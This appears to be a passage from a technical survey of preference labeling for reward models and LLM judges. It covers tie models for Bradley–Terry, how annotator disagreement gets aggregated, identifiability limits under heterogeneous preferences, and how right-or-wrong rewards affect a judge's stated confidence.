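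One objection to this argument is that one career may be better, or the two may be exactly equal, and we can't tell which. Chang replies with the case of someone who tastes coffee and jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. She knows everything relevant and has authority over what tastes better to her, so it is unclear what fact she could be missing.

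Others attribute the difficulty to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and in the same way it may be indeterminate, for some pairs, whether one option is better. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the small improvement argument can't distinguish this indeterminacy from genuine incomparability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some philosophers favor the vagueness explanation because it is simpler, since everyone already accepts that words are vague and no further relation between values is needed.

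Chang thinks such options are comparable, but in a fourth way beside "better", "worse" and "equally good", which she calls being on a par. To argue that they are comparable, she considers the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, and imagines a row of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, from Michelangelo down to a very bad one. Mozart is comparable with the bad sculptor, because he is more creative. If one small step can't turn comparable artists into incomparable ones, he must be comparable with every sculptor in the row, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, answers that this argument is most plausibly a version of the puzzle of the heap, in which taking away one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but repeating the step leads to the false conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

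A developer doesn't need to settle this dispute, but the answer affects how useful a forced label is. If the annotator just doesn't know which option is better, there is a right label that a better annotator might find, but there is no right label if the options are on a par. The Stanford entry describes an account by Wlodek Rabinowicz on which two options are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either. The five readers who chose A and the three who chose B could then all be reasonable, and making the other two choose would only add noise.

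A consistent verdict doesn't show that the options can be ranked. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) discusses an algorithm that picks B over A every time, even when either option is slightly improved, probably because its ordering places B higher. J1 also rewards a judge for consistency, whether or not the responses can be ranked.

### Adding ties to Bradley–Terry

The two best-known extensions of the Bradley–Terry model to cover ties are by Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970). The formulas below follow Chen, Yang and colleagues, with $\lambda = e^r$ for a response with score $r$.

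Rao and Kupper supposed that a judge can't perceive very small differences and declares a tie when the difference falls below a threshold. Their model is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A + \nu\lambda_B}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2-1)\lambda_A\lambda_B}{(\lambda_A+\nu\lambda_B)(\lambda_B+\nu\lambda_A)}$$

where $\nu \geq 1$ and the threshold is $\ln\nu$. The first formula is the same as $\sigma(r_A - r_B - \ln\nu)$, so A needs a lead equal to the threshold to win half the time.

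Davidson wanted ties to leave the ratio of A's wins to B's wins unchanged, and made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B+2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B+2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_A\lambda_B}}$$

Here $\nu \geq 0$. Some texts write $\nu$ in place of $2\nu$, which changes the parameter's value but not the scores. Both models reduce to Bradley–Terry when there are no ties ($\nu = 1$ in the first model, $\nu = 0$ in the second).

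Both the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models can reproduce the 5–3–2 split exactly. In the Rao–Kupper model, A wins half the time when $\lambda_A = \nu\lambda_B$, and B wins 30% of the time when $\nu\lambda_A/\lambda_B = 7/3$. Together these give $\lambda_A/\lambda_B = \sqrt{7/3} \approx 1.53$, a lead of 0.42 for A, with $\nu$ also 1.53. In Davidson's model, $\lambda_A/\lambda_B$ is the ratio of wins, 5/3, so the lead is 0.51, and $\nu$ is 0.26.

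| Treatment of the two ties | A's lead over B |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.51 |
| Count half a win for each side | 0.41 |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.42 |
| Davidson | 0.51 |

Davidson's model gives the same lead as dropping the ties, but it also keeps a 20% chance of a tie, which a developer who drops them can't recover. We can't tell which tie model is better from one pair of responses, because each has two adjustable numbers and fits any split in which all three answers occur. The difference matters only when one value of $\nu$ has to fit many pairs.

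Liu and colleagues used the Rao–Kupper form to show that when annotators must choose and break their ties at random, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices underestimates the lead, because each side gets half of the ties on average. For the condolence replies, the lead shrinks only from 0.42 to 0.41. If two equal responses would tie half the time ($\nu = 3$), a true lead of 1 shrinks to 0.77. The proof assumes that annotators who see a tie are equally likely to pick either side. If they tend to pick the longer response instead, the scores would also be biased toward longer responses.

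Both models treat a tie as a sign that two scores are close, whatever the reader meant by it. The Rao–Kupper threshold can even produce the pattern of preferences used in the small-improvement argument. Suppose a reader notices only differences above 1, and A scores 4.5, B 5 and A+ 5.6. The reader will prefer A+ to A but call both of them tied with B, although the three scores have a definite order. Larger improvements would help to show whether a tie comes from missing small differences. If A ties with B and then improves by more than twice the threshold, a reader who merely misses small differences must prefer it to B, so a reader who still can't choose has some other reason.

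### Training on ties

Three papers in 2024 applied these models to the training of language models. Chen, Yang and colleagues first tested ordinary DPO on near-ties. For translation, they had a model write 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher-scoring one marked as the winner. Adding the tied pairs made DPO perform worse in both translation and summarization, which supports the common practice of discarding such pairs.

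This loss came from labeling tied pairs as preferences. When the team replaced Bradley–Terry with either tie model and labeled the pairs as ties, it could add them without the loss. Ordinary DPO pushes the implied scores of two tied responses apart, while the new versions push them together. Adding tied pairs also kept the policy closer to its starting point, even in ordinary DPO.

Guo and colleagues used the Rao–Kupper form and varied the share of ties in their training data from 0% to 30%. Their method predicted preferences better than DPO, both on data like the training set and on RewardBench. It also beat DPO when the training data had no ties, so part of the benefit seems to come from the threshold, which makes the policy separate clear pairs by a wider margin.

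Liu and colleagues also found that a model with ties beat plain Bradley–Terry. Their main stated limitation is that they had no preference data with ties labeled by people, so they used labels from open-source language models. Guo and colleagues also derived ties automatically, from equal GPT-4 scores, and Chen, Yang and colleagues derived theirs from an automatic metric or a trained model's small margins. These experiments show that training can use a tie label, but they provide little evidence about the ties people report when two responses are good in different ways.

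*Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts from a Bradley–Terry objective with ties to train a reward model that scores videos. The term for ties doesn't limit the gap between scores when a pair has a clear winner, so the objective kept favoring larger gaps, and the model learned superficial differences between real and generated videos. Cheng and colleagues had to cap the gap on these easy pairs.

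### Seven right answers

A benchmark can test whether a reward model treats equally good answers alike. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 prompts for this purpose among its 1,865. One prompt asks for a color of the rainbow. It has seven right answers, and a reward model should not score "red" far above "green".

The score for this Ties subset combines two tests. Every right answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one should be larger than the spread among the right answers. Suppose a reward model gives two right answers, "red" and "green", scores of 6 and 5, and gives the best wrong answer 4.5. It passes the first test but fails the second, because the gap of 0.5 is smaller than the spread of 1. A policy trained on these scores would gain more by switching from "green"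 to "red" than by switching from the wrong answer to "green".

The leading models scored from about 67 to 91 out of 100 on the ties subset. The model with the best overall score, a small reward model from Skywork, got 81.2, while two larger judges from Contextual AI got just over 90. Good performance elsewhere doesn't guarantee that a model treats equally good answers the same.

The Ties subset covers only the simplest kind of tie, where anyone can check that all seven colors are correct. A reward model could get full marks on it and still arbitrarily score one condolence reply far above the others. Even this simple test is awkward for judges that must pick a winner. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) asks judges to choose the best of four responses and left the subset out because it didn't fit that format.

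### Why a third verdict is not enough

One remedy for forced choices is to let the judge answer "tie" and reward it when the gold label is also "tie". This works if people agree that the responses are equal, but not if they disagree about which is better.

Suppose that 45% of people prefer A, 45% prefer B and 10% see a tie. The developer asks one person at random and stores the answer as the gold label. The judge's expected reward is then the share of people who would have given the same answer:

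| People's answers (A–B–tie) | Reward for "A" | Reward for "B" | Reward for "tie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45–45–10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 50–30–20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 5–5–90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

In the first row the public is evenly divided, but "tie" gets the lowest reward of the three verdicts. A judge that has the exact split does best by picking a side. If the developer instead stores the most common answer, "tie" gets no reward, because the label must be "A" or "B". When equal numbers of people prefer A and B, "tie" becomes the best verdict only if more than a third of people see a tie themselves. Those people are reporting their own indifference, and their number doesn't measure how divided the others are.

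A developer could store "tie" whenever the camps are the same size. The judge would then earn its reward for answering "tie" in both the first row and the last, where nine people in ten don't mind which response they get. The rule is also fragile, because a split of 46–44–10 would change the label back to "A".

Partial credit has a similar drawback. Suppose a judge gets half a point when either its verdict or the gold label is "tie", but not both. In the first row, "tie" then scores 0.55 and "A" scores 0.50. "Tie" scores higher than "A" whenever A's lead over B, in percentage points, is smaller than the percentage of people who see a tie. For the condolence replies, both figures are 20, so both verdicts score 0.6. This scoring favors "tie" when people are evenly divided, but also when hardly anyone has a preference, so the verdict doesn't distinguish the two cases.

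## Many annotators, one label

The developer in the condolence example reduced ten answers to one label by storing the most common answer. Developers of real datasets also average ratings, defer to an expert or ask a stronger model. Each method discards different information, and the choice of method can change which response wins, even with the same annotators.

### From several judgments to a gold label

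Majority vote is the usual way to combine annotators' labels into one, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Diverging Preferences*. The resulting label doesn't show how many annotators disagreed or who they were, and losing track of who they were matters most when they come from one group. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) infers the rules behind different groups' safety ratings and points out that a model trained on majority labels wouldn't learn that certain groups consider some content harmful.

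Naming one winner can also discard a response that most people accept. If eight of ten readers find reply A acceptable and seven find reply B acceptable, both have majority support, but only A gets the label. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reports that for 79% of the prompts in its data, at least one other response met the same majority threshold as the winner.

Averaging graded ratings keeps some information about preference strength, but developers often remove some ratings first. Up to five annotators rated each sample in *HelpSteer2* (2024), an open preference dataset, and the developers kept the three ratings that agreed most. Wang and colleagues used the same rule for HelpSteer3-Preference. Suppose five people score a pair 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3, where positive scores favor the second response. All five scores average 0, but the three closest average 1.67, which rounds to 2, so the pair is labeled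 as a clear preference for the second response. The rule removes careless ratings, but it can also remove ratings from careful annotators who disagree with the others.

Using an expert's decision as the label makes sense when other annotators lack the knowledge to judge, as with the drug interaction in the previous section. But experts also disagree. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports that in MultiPref, a dataset in which two screened experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair of responses, the two experts gave different answers 50.1% of the time. If a developer stores only one expert's answer, the label may therefore depend on which expert the developer chose.

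When a stronger model supplies the label, the dataset may contain no record of human disagreement. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rates responses on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, according to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025). Anyone who uses such ratings to pick a single winner must decide how much each quality counts.

### When a minority cares more

Votes don't record preference strength. Suppose we could measure how much each of the ten readers values the two condolence replies, on a scale from 0 to 10:

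| Readers | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Five who chose A | 6 | 5 |
| Three who chose B | 2 | 7 |
| Two who saw a tie | 6 | 6 |
| Average of all ten | 4.8 | 5.8 |

Reply A wins the vote by five to three, but reply B has the higher average value. The five readers who prefer A would lose one point each if they got B, while the three who prefer B would lose five points each if they got A. The stored label would also be "A" if all the readers had cared equally.

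The average isn't automatically better than a vote, because it assumes that a point means the same for every reader and gives people a reason to exaggerate. A vote avoids both problems by giving everyone equal weight, which is itself a decision about what counts. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that no way of combining differing preferences is value-neutral. It cites Arrow's theorem, an impossibility result about voting, but concedes that the theorem's conditions don't carry over directly to RLHF. The table supports the same conclusion without relying on the theorem.

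The strength of a preference also matters when only one person's preferences count. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, consider a developer choosing between two models. One corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and the other improves the wording on two prompts. Counting wins favors the second model two to one. They prove that no training method that uses only wins and losses can always find the model the developer prefers.

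To measure how strongly annotators preferred one response to another, one study asked how much they would pay to replace one with the other. It collected more than 25,000 of these judgments, which took about 6–10% longer than asking for a winner. On new pairs, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than one trained on wins and losses. Some advantage was to be expected because only the first model was trained on amounts. The payments were hypothetical. The method also rescales each annotator's amounts to a common spread, so someone who cares intensely about most pairs counts the same as someone who hardly cares about any. Comparing the strength of different people's preferences therefore still requires a value judgment.

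### What anonymous comparisons can identify

Preference datasets usually contain one judgment each from many people, often with no record of who gave it, so even a large collection of votes doesn't necessarily show how strongly any one person prefers a response. If a developer could ask one person the same question many times, the Bradley–Terry model would convert how often they chose each response into a difference between the responses' scores.

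Suppose 60% of the votes favor A. They could come from a population in which everyone has a lead of 0.41 for A, or from one in which 70% of people have a lead of 1.79 for A and 30% have a lead of 10 for B. The second population favors B by 1.75 on average, even though it produces the same votes as the first.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that this problem is general. The paper divides users into types, each with its own reward function. With at least two types and two responses, no method can reliably learn from anonymous comparisons which response has the higher average reward. Even unlimited votes don't help, because two populations can produce the same votes while differing on which response has the higher average.

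Shirali and colleagues focus on the average of people's rewards because choices reveal each person's rewards only up to an added constant. They show that only a weighted sum of those rewards, possibly plus a constant, gives the same ranking whatever the unknown constants are. The equal-weight average is the natural case.

The table of condolence replies shows why other rules fail. A rule that protects the least satisfied reader picks B, because the lowest value is 5 for B and 2 for A. If both values were 5 points higher for each of the three readers who chose B, they would make the same choices, but the lowest value would be 6 for A and still 5 for B, so the rule would pick A. The average would still favor B by one point.

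Standard training doesn't maximize the average reward either. With enough data, DPO ranks responses by how often a randomly chosen person prefers them to a randomly chosen alternative, a quantity known in voting theory as the Borda count. Shirali and colleagues illustrate the difference with summaries of three lengths:

| User type (one third each) | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
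| Strongly prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but DPO ranks them first. A random user picks medium over short, or over long, about 50.3% of the time. In each comparison, two groups give medium a reward one point higher, so their users choose it 73% of the time. The remaining group strongly prefers the other summary, but its chance of choosing medium can't fall below zero.

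The ranking also depends on which alternatives the developer included. Using rewards estimated from 1,519 survey questions, Shirali and colleagues found that changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons could alter the Borda ranking of answers for 306 questions, and the top answer for 136. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) helps explain this. Comparison data encode the probability that one response beats another for a given prompt. Each person in a mixed population may fit a Bradley–Terry model, but one set of scores generally can't reproduce the probabilities for the whole population. Training then finds the closest approximation, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often.

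A developer who knows which two answers came from the same person, even without knowing who that person is, can learn something about how much users vary. Shirali and colleagues use this information to correct DPO approximately. If every type of user labels every pair, they can recover the best policy exactly, but their method uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that with more than three types, no training loss of this kind can use the other pairs and still guarantee the best policy. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores, which takes more resources.

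One test simulated three types of user who preferred different response lengths. The method that used every type's labels increased agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model, and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. These gains are modest, and real users aren't neatly sorted into types. Shirali and colleagues call how to aggregate preferences a social and policy question, since a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

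Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility can be lost because of the missing information. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. It depends on $\beta$, which describes how closely people's choices follow their utilities. If each user provides one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about $\beta/2$, so at $\beta = 5$ some populations could have had about 2.5 times the average utility they got. RLHF's distortion is at least about twice as high for large $\beta$, and can grow exponentially with $\beta$ when the policy has to stay close to its starting point. Nash learning, which aims for a policy that does well in pairwise votes against any rival, comes close to the lower limit. These are worst cases, so typical losses may be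 much smaller.

### Disagreement that isn't noise

Majority vote would be a good remedy if annotators disagreed only because of random mistakes, since independent mistakes tend to cancel out. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption on MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. They counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about the winner, excluding pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Divided pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

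They then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, grouped under unclear tasks, response style, refusals and errors. One pair could have several causes. These were some of the most common:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
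| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. The categories rest on the researchers' own reading, and the researchers agreed only moderately when they sorted the same examples (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). Even so, the results don't fit the idea that one annotator is usually right and the other careless. Someone who prefers a 53-word answer about gold and silver necklaces and someone who prefers a 356-word answer can both be right about what they want.

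Reward models trained on these datasets scored the preferred response higher by a similar margin whether or not the annotators had agreed. This was true even when the training data contained every annotator's label, so keeping the labels isn't enough if the model reduces them to a single score. On MultiPref, an LLM judge that could declare a tie picked a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%).

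Some of these verdicts settle a dispute about policy. When people disagreed over whether a model should have complied with a request, the judge chose the response that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. For requests with several possible meanings, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several meanings and 6.94 to those that asked the user what they meant. Asking is a reasonable policy, but a model that follows it would score lower with this judge.

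Views can also differ between groups. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) cite research in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. In another study they cite, people from eight countries differed strongly over how harmful sexually explicit language was, but all rated support for mass murder as very harmful. A majority label for explicit language would therefore depend on how many people the developer recruited from each country.

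Jha tested whether changing the group of annotators changes the labels. To avoid breaking ties within a group, the main analysis used the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The groups gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs and named opposite winners in 9.2%. On MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts named opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparable cases.

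These figures show that a label can depend on who happened to give it, but not that expertise made the difference. Suppose 80% of a single population prefers A and 20% prefers B. If we draw two pairs of people at random and keep only the cases where the members of each pair agree, the two pairs will still choose opposite winners about 11% of the time. A fair test would also compare random groups of the same kind of annotator. There is some evidence that the experts and crowdworkers do differ, because all three LLM judges that Jha tested agreed more with the crowdworkers, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Jha first attributed this gap to noisy labels, then withdrew the explanation because the most consistent judge showed the smallest gap.

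Both groups' labels ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order. Disagreements over individual pairs can cancel out in an average, but whether the order stays the same depends on how far apart the models are. Jha estimates that, if the models were evenly spread over the same range of win rates, changing the annotators would alter the order with a probability of 28% for six models, 86% for ten and more than 99.9% for twenty. A stable ranking of a few models is therefore weak evidence that different annotators would give the same individual labels, which are what a judge learns from.

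### Same observations, different winners

Two people may choose different condolence replies because they see different things in them, or because they see the same things and weigh them differently. In *JudgeProfile*, a study from Meta, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations. They collected 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets and had 21 LLM judges choose a winner for each pair. The judges also compared the responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth, factual accuracy and level of detail, without being asked which was better overall. Each attribute comparison was a separate query, repeated with the response order reversed, for a total of 182.7 million queries.

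The main analysis left out two small models with severe position bias. Pairs of the remaining 19 judges agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they chose different winners. For one request for a home workout, eight judges preferred response A and eleven preferred B. All 19 found B more specific, and all 18 whose answer on insight stayed the same when the order of the responses changed found A more insightful.

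The 85.9% agreement rate covers only comparisons in which both judges gave a definite answer that stayed the same when the responses swapped places. When the judges picked different winners, about 22% of possible comparisons met this condition. With a single reading of each attribute, agreement drops to 69.5%. On a matched set of pairs, single-reading agreement on attributes was no higher than agreement on winners (76.5% against 76.7%). The 85.9% therefore reflects differences that both judges can identify reliably, and is weak evidence of agreement on subtler ones.

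The average also hides variation between attributes. Judges who chose different winners agreed about harmfulness in 91.5% of comparisons, but about the correctness of the final answer in only 66.0% and about factual accuracy in only 64.2%. Correctness strongly influences which response a judge prefers, so some disputes over the winner are probably disputes about facts. A developer should try to settle these by checking the answer.

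Cao and colleagues also ran a small study with seven human raters, using 21 cases on which the models had disagreed. Pairs of raters agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time and on attributes 92.8% of the time. The researchers hand-picked cases with differences that were easy to inspect, and asked about only two or three attributes in each. The raters also chose a winner before comparing the attributes, which may have influenced their answers. The study shows that people can agree about the qualities of two responses and still disagree about the winner, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

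To measure priorities, the team fitted a formula that predicts each judge's verdict from its attribute comparisons:

$$P(\text{the judge picks } A) \approx \sigma\Big(b + \sum_k w_k d_k\Big)$$

Here $d_k$ is 1 if the judge finds more of attribute $k$ in A, −1 if it finds more in B, and 0 if it gives no consistent answer. The weight $w_k$ is how strongly the attribute counts towards the verdict, and $b$ allows for a general leaning towards one side. The weights work like those in a rubric, except that the team inferred them from a judge's choices.

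Each judge's weights were much the same when the team fitted them on different halves of the data, but the weights differed between judges. They still differed when all judges' formulas used the same attribute comparisons, so differences in what the judges saw can't fully explain the variation. Google's Gemma-3-27B gave empathy more weight than correctness, while its successor, Gemma-4-31B, gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness. Even when two judges had at least 20 reliable attribute comparisons in common and agreed on all of them, they chose different winners 14.5% of the time.

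Changing the weights alone brought the judges closer to the datasets' labels. The team kept each judge's attribute comparisons and fitted new weights for each dataset, using three quarters of its labeled pairs. On the remaining quarter, average agreement rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Part of the gain came from one benchmark with very clear differences in style, but without it the average gain was still 3.99 percentage points. The team also compared this method with fine-tuning on four judges. With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting did better on all four. With all the labels, fine-tuning did better on three, perhaps because fixed weights can't capture priorities that change from one prompt to another.

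A judge can agree more often with reference labels without judging better. Some of the labels came from people, some from AI models and some from benchmark designers, and they reflect different priorities. Always picking the longer response matches 79% of the labels in a dataset called Nectar, but only 27% in one part of the PPE benchmark. A judge can therefore improve on one dataset by adopting a priority that makes it worse on another. Each label records which response won, but not the priorities behind the choice.

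### When one label is enough

Röttger and colleagues distinguish *descriptive* annotation, which asks people for their own views, from *prescriptive* annotation, which asks them to apply one view set out in guidelines. A social media company enforcing its hate speech policy needs prescriptive labels, which record whether a post breaks the policy regardless of the annotators' own views. If annotators disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the company can correct both problems. In this setting, a majority vote reduces errors without overruling anyone's preference.

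To show that guidelines can have this effect, the researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three equal groups and gave each group the same 200 Twitter posts:

| What the annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally found the post hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
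| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa is the counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. Asking about criteria made no difference by itself. People given only a short definition seem to have applied their own views, and they disagreed about much the same posts as those asked for a personal opinion.

Fixed criteria can also make labels depend less on which model supplies them. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), one language model judged 2,400 responses on criteria such as correctness and completeness. When three other models repeated the work, 91.7% of the resulting pairs kept the same preference and 1.2% reversed. The models agreed less about whether a response was faithful to its sources, with a kappa of 0.38, so this criterion still left room for interpretation. Models may also agree because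 they share biases.

A single label is defensible if the organization has good reason to set the standard, the guidelines are detailed enough to decide the case, and nobody later treats the label as a record of what people prefer. Suppose a bereavement charity runs the chatbot, and its counselors decide that replies should invite the person to talk about the death before offering practical advice. All ten readers, including the three who prefer B, could agree that reply A meets this standard and reply B doesn't. The label "A" would then be correct, and another ten readers would probably choose it too.

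The charity has still decided what matters most to someone in grief. Under the guidelines, the counselors make that value judgment instead of the readers, and high agreement shows only that annotators applied the rule consistently. The counselors' experience may justify the rule, and others can challenge it because the counselors wrote it down. A company whose assistant serves people in many countries needs a stronger argument for applying one standard of warmth or directness to all of them. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing which belief to encode can disregard minority views if the people who hold them have no part in the choice.

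The defense fails when the instructions are only to choose the "more helpful" response, because annotators then have to decide what helpfulness means. A developer who treats their disagreements as errors gets neither a survey of opinion nor a consistently applied standard. More annotators would improve the survey, but Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion on one item takes dozens or even hundreds of people. With three to five annotators, a developer can learn that people disagree about a pair, but gets only a rough idea of how the wider public would split.

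## What a right-or-wrong reward does to confidence

Even if a developer could pay dozens of annotators to label every pair and knew exactly how people divided, a judge rewarded with 1 for matching the gold label and 0 otherwise would still learn to give the same verdict every time on a given pair. The reward would also give it no incentive to report its confidence accurately.

### Why the judge always says "A"

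Of the eight people who took a side over the condolence replies, five, or 62.5%, chose A. Suppose the developer draws one of the eight at random and stores that person's choice as the gold label. A judge's output is partly random, so it may give different verdicts on the same pair. If it says "A" with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$E[R] = 0.625\,q + 0.375\,(1-q) = 0.375 + 0.25\,q$$

The expected reward rises linearly with $q$ and is highest at $q = 1$, where the judge always says "A". That judge would average 0.625, while one that copied the split and said "A" 62.5% of the time would average 0.53. If only 51% of people preferred A, the expected reward would be $0.49 + 0.02q$, and always saying "A" would still be best. Unless the vote is split exactly evenly, training moves the judge towards certainty, and the size of the lead affects only how fast.

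Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that, unless the objective also rewards variety, every best solution puts all the model's probability on a single correct output, including the reasoning. This claim is too strong. The reward removes variety in the verdict but not necessarily in the reasoning, because if several lines of reasoning end in "A", a judge that varies between them earns just as much.

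A penalty for drifting from the starting point can keep the judge from becoming certain. If the penalty has weight $\beta$ and the judge began by saying "A" half the time, the best probability of "A" for the condolence replies is $\sigma(0.25/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is 92%, compared with 55% for a pair that people split 51 to 49. With $\beta = 0.001$, which Agnihotri and Kapoor used in their mathematics runs, both probabilities are practically 100%.

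GRPO's division by the standard deviation speeds up the last part of this process. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the effect for rewards of 1 and 0. The division changes the training objective from a prompt's success rate $s$ to $2\arcsin\sqrt{s}$, which gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. For the judge, in large groups, the push towards "A" is proportional to $q(1-q)$ without the division and to $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ with it. The division therefore doubles the push when the judge outputs "A" half the time and makes it ten times as strong when the judge outputs "A" 99% of the time.

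### Sampled and stated confidence

A judge's confidence can mean how often it says "A" over repeated attempts, or how sure it says it is when asked. One judge could say "A" every time but report being 62% sure, while another could say "A" in 62% of its attempts but claim 99% certainty whichever verdict it gives. The right-or-wrong reward favors the first judge's verdicts, but it doesn't depend on either judge's stated certainty.

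A judge has to pick a label, so it isn't dishonest to always pick the likelier one. This becomes a problem when a developer runs the judge ten times and treats the vote as a measure of how close the pair is, because after enough training the vote will be ten to nil both for the condolence replies and for a pair on which everyone agrees.

Any change that right-or-wrong training makes to a model's stated confidence is a side effect. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested for such changes by training a 7-billion-parameter model with a right-or-wrong reward on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two different paragraphs. They then had the model complete a sentence giving its confidence in its answer as a number from 0 to 100. The number was almost always between 90 and 100, although only 63% of the model's answers were right.

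Ma and colleagues ran similar tests after training on mathematics, as did Lee and Lee (2026) in *RL-ARC*. The table shows stated confidence before and after right-or-wrong training. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means confidence doesn't help tell them apart.

| Test | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
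| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 39.7 → 63.0 | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Same model, six other datasets | 53.3 → 53.9 | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 56.1 → 72.9 | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 46.4 → 57.4 | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.61 → 0.53 |
| Lee and Lee, mathematics | 55.6 → 66.6 | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| Same model, six other datasets | 51.4 → 47.2 | 0.34 → 0.48 | 0.65 → 0.55 |

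After right-or-wrong training, calibration error fell every time on the kind of task the models trained on, although papers in this area often say that such training damages calibration. The models were already far too confident, and their accuracy rose towards their confidence. On other subjects, where accuracy hardly changed or fell, calibration error grew. AUROC fell in five of the six rows, so confidence usually became a poorer guide to which answers were wrong.

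A model that is always nearly certain can look well calibrated by luck. Damani and colleagues found that their model trained with a right-or-wrong reward looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, because its stated confidence was 85–100% on every question and it was right about 90% of the time.

Ma and colleagues also measured confidence from the probability the model assigned to its own output, which is closer to sampled confidence. During right-or-wrong training, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The straight-line formula predicts this narrowing, although these were mathematics problems with fixed answers.

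### Rewarding an honest number

Damani and colleagues' remedy is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model writes a confidence $q$ after its answer, and the reward subtracts the Brier score:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - (q - \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}])^2$$

Here $q$ is the stated confidence, no longer the frequency of "A". If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

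$$E[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is the penalty for misreporting confidence, which is zero only when $q = p$. An honest report gets an average reward of $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. On the condolence replies, answering "A" with 62.5% confidence gets an average reward of 0.39. Reporting 100% confidence in "A" lowers this to 0.25, and answering "B" with an honest 37.5% confidence gets only 0.14.

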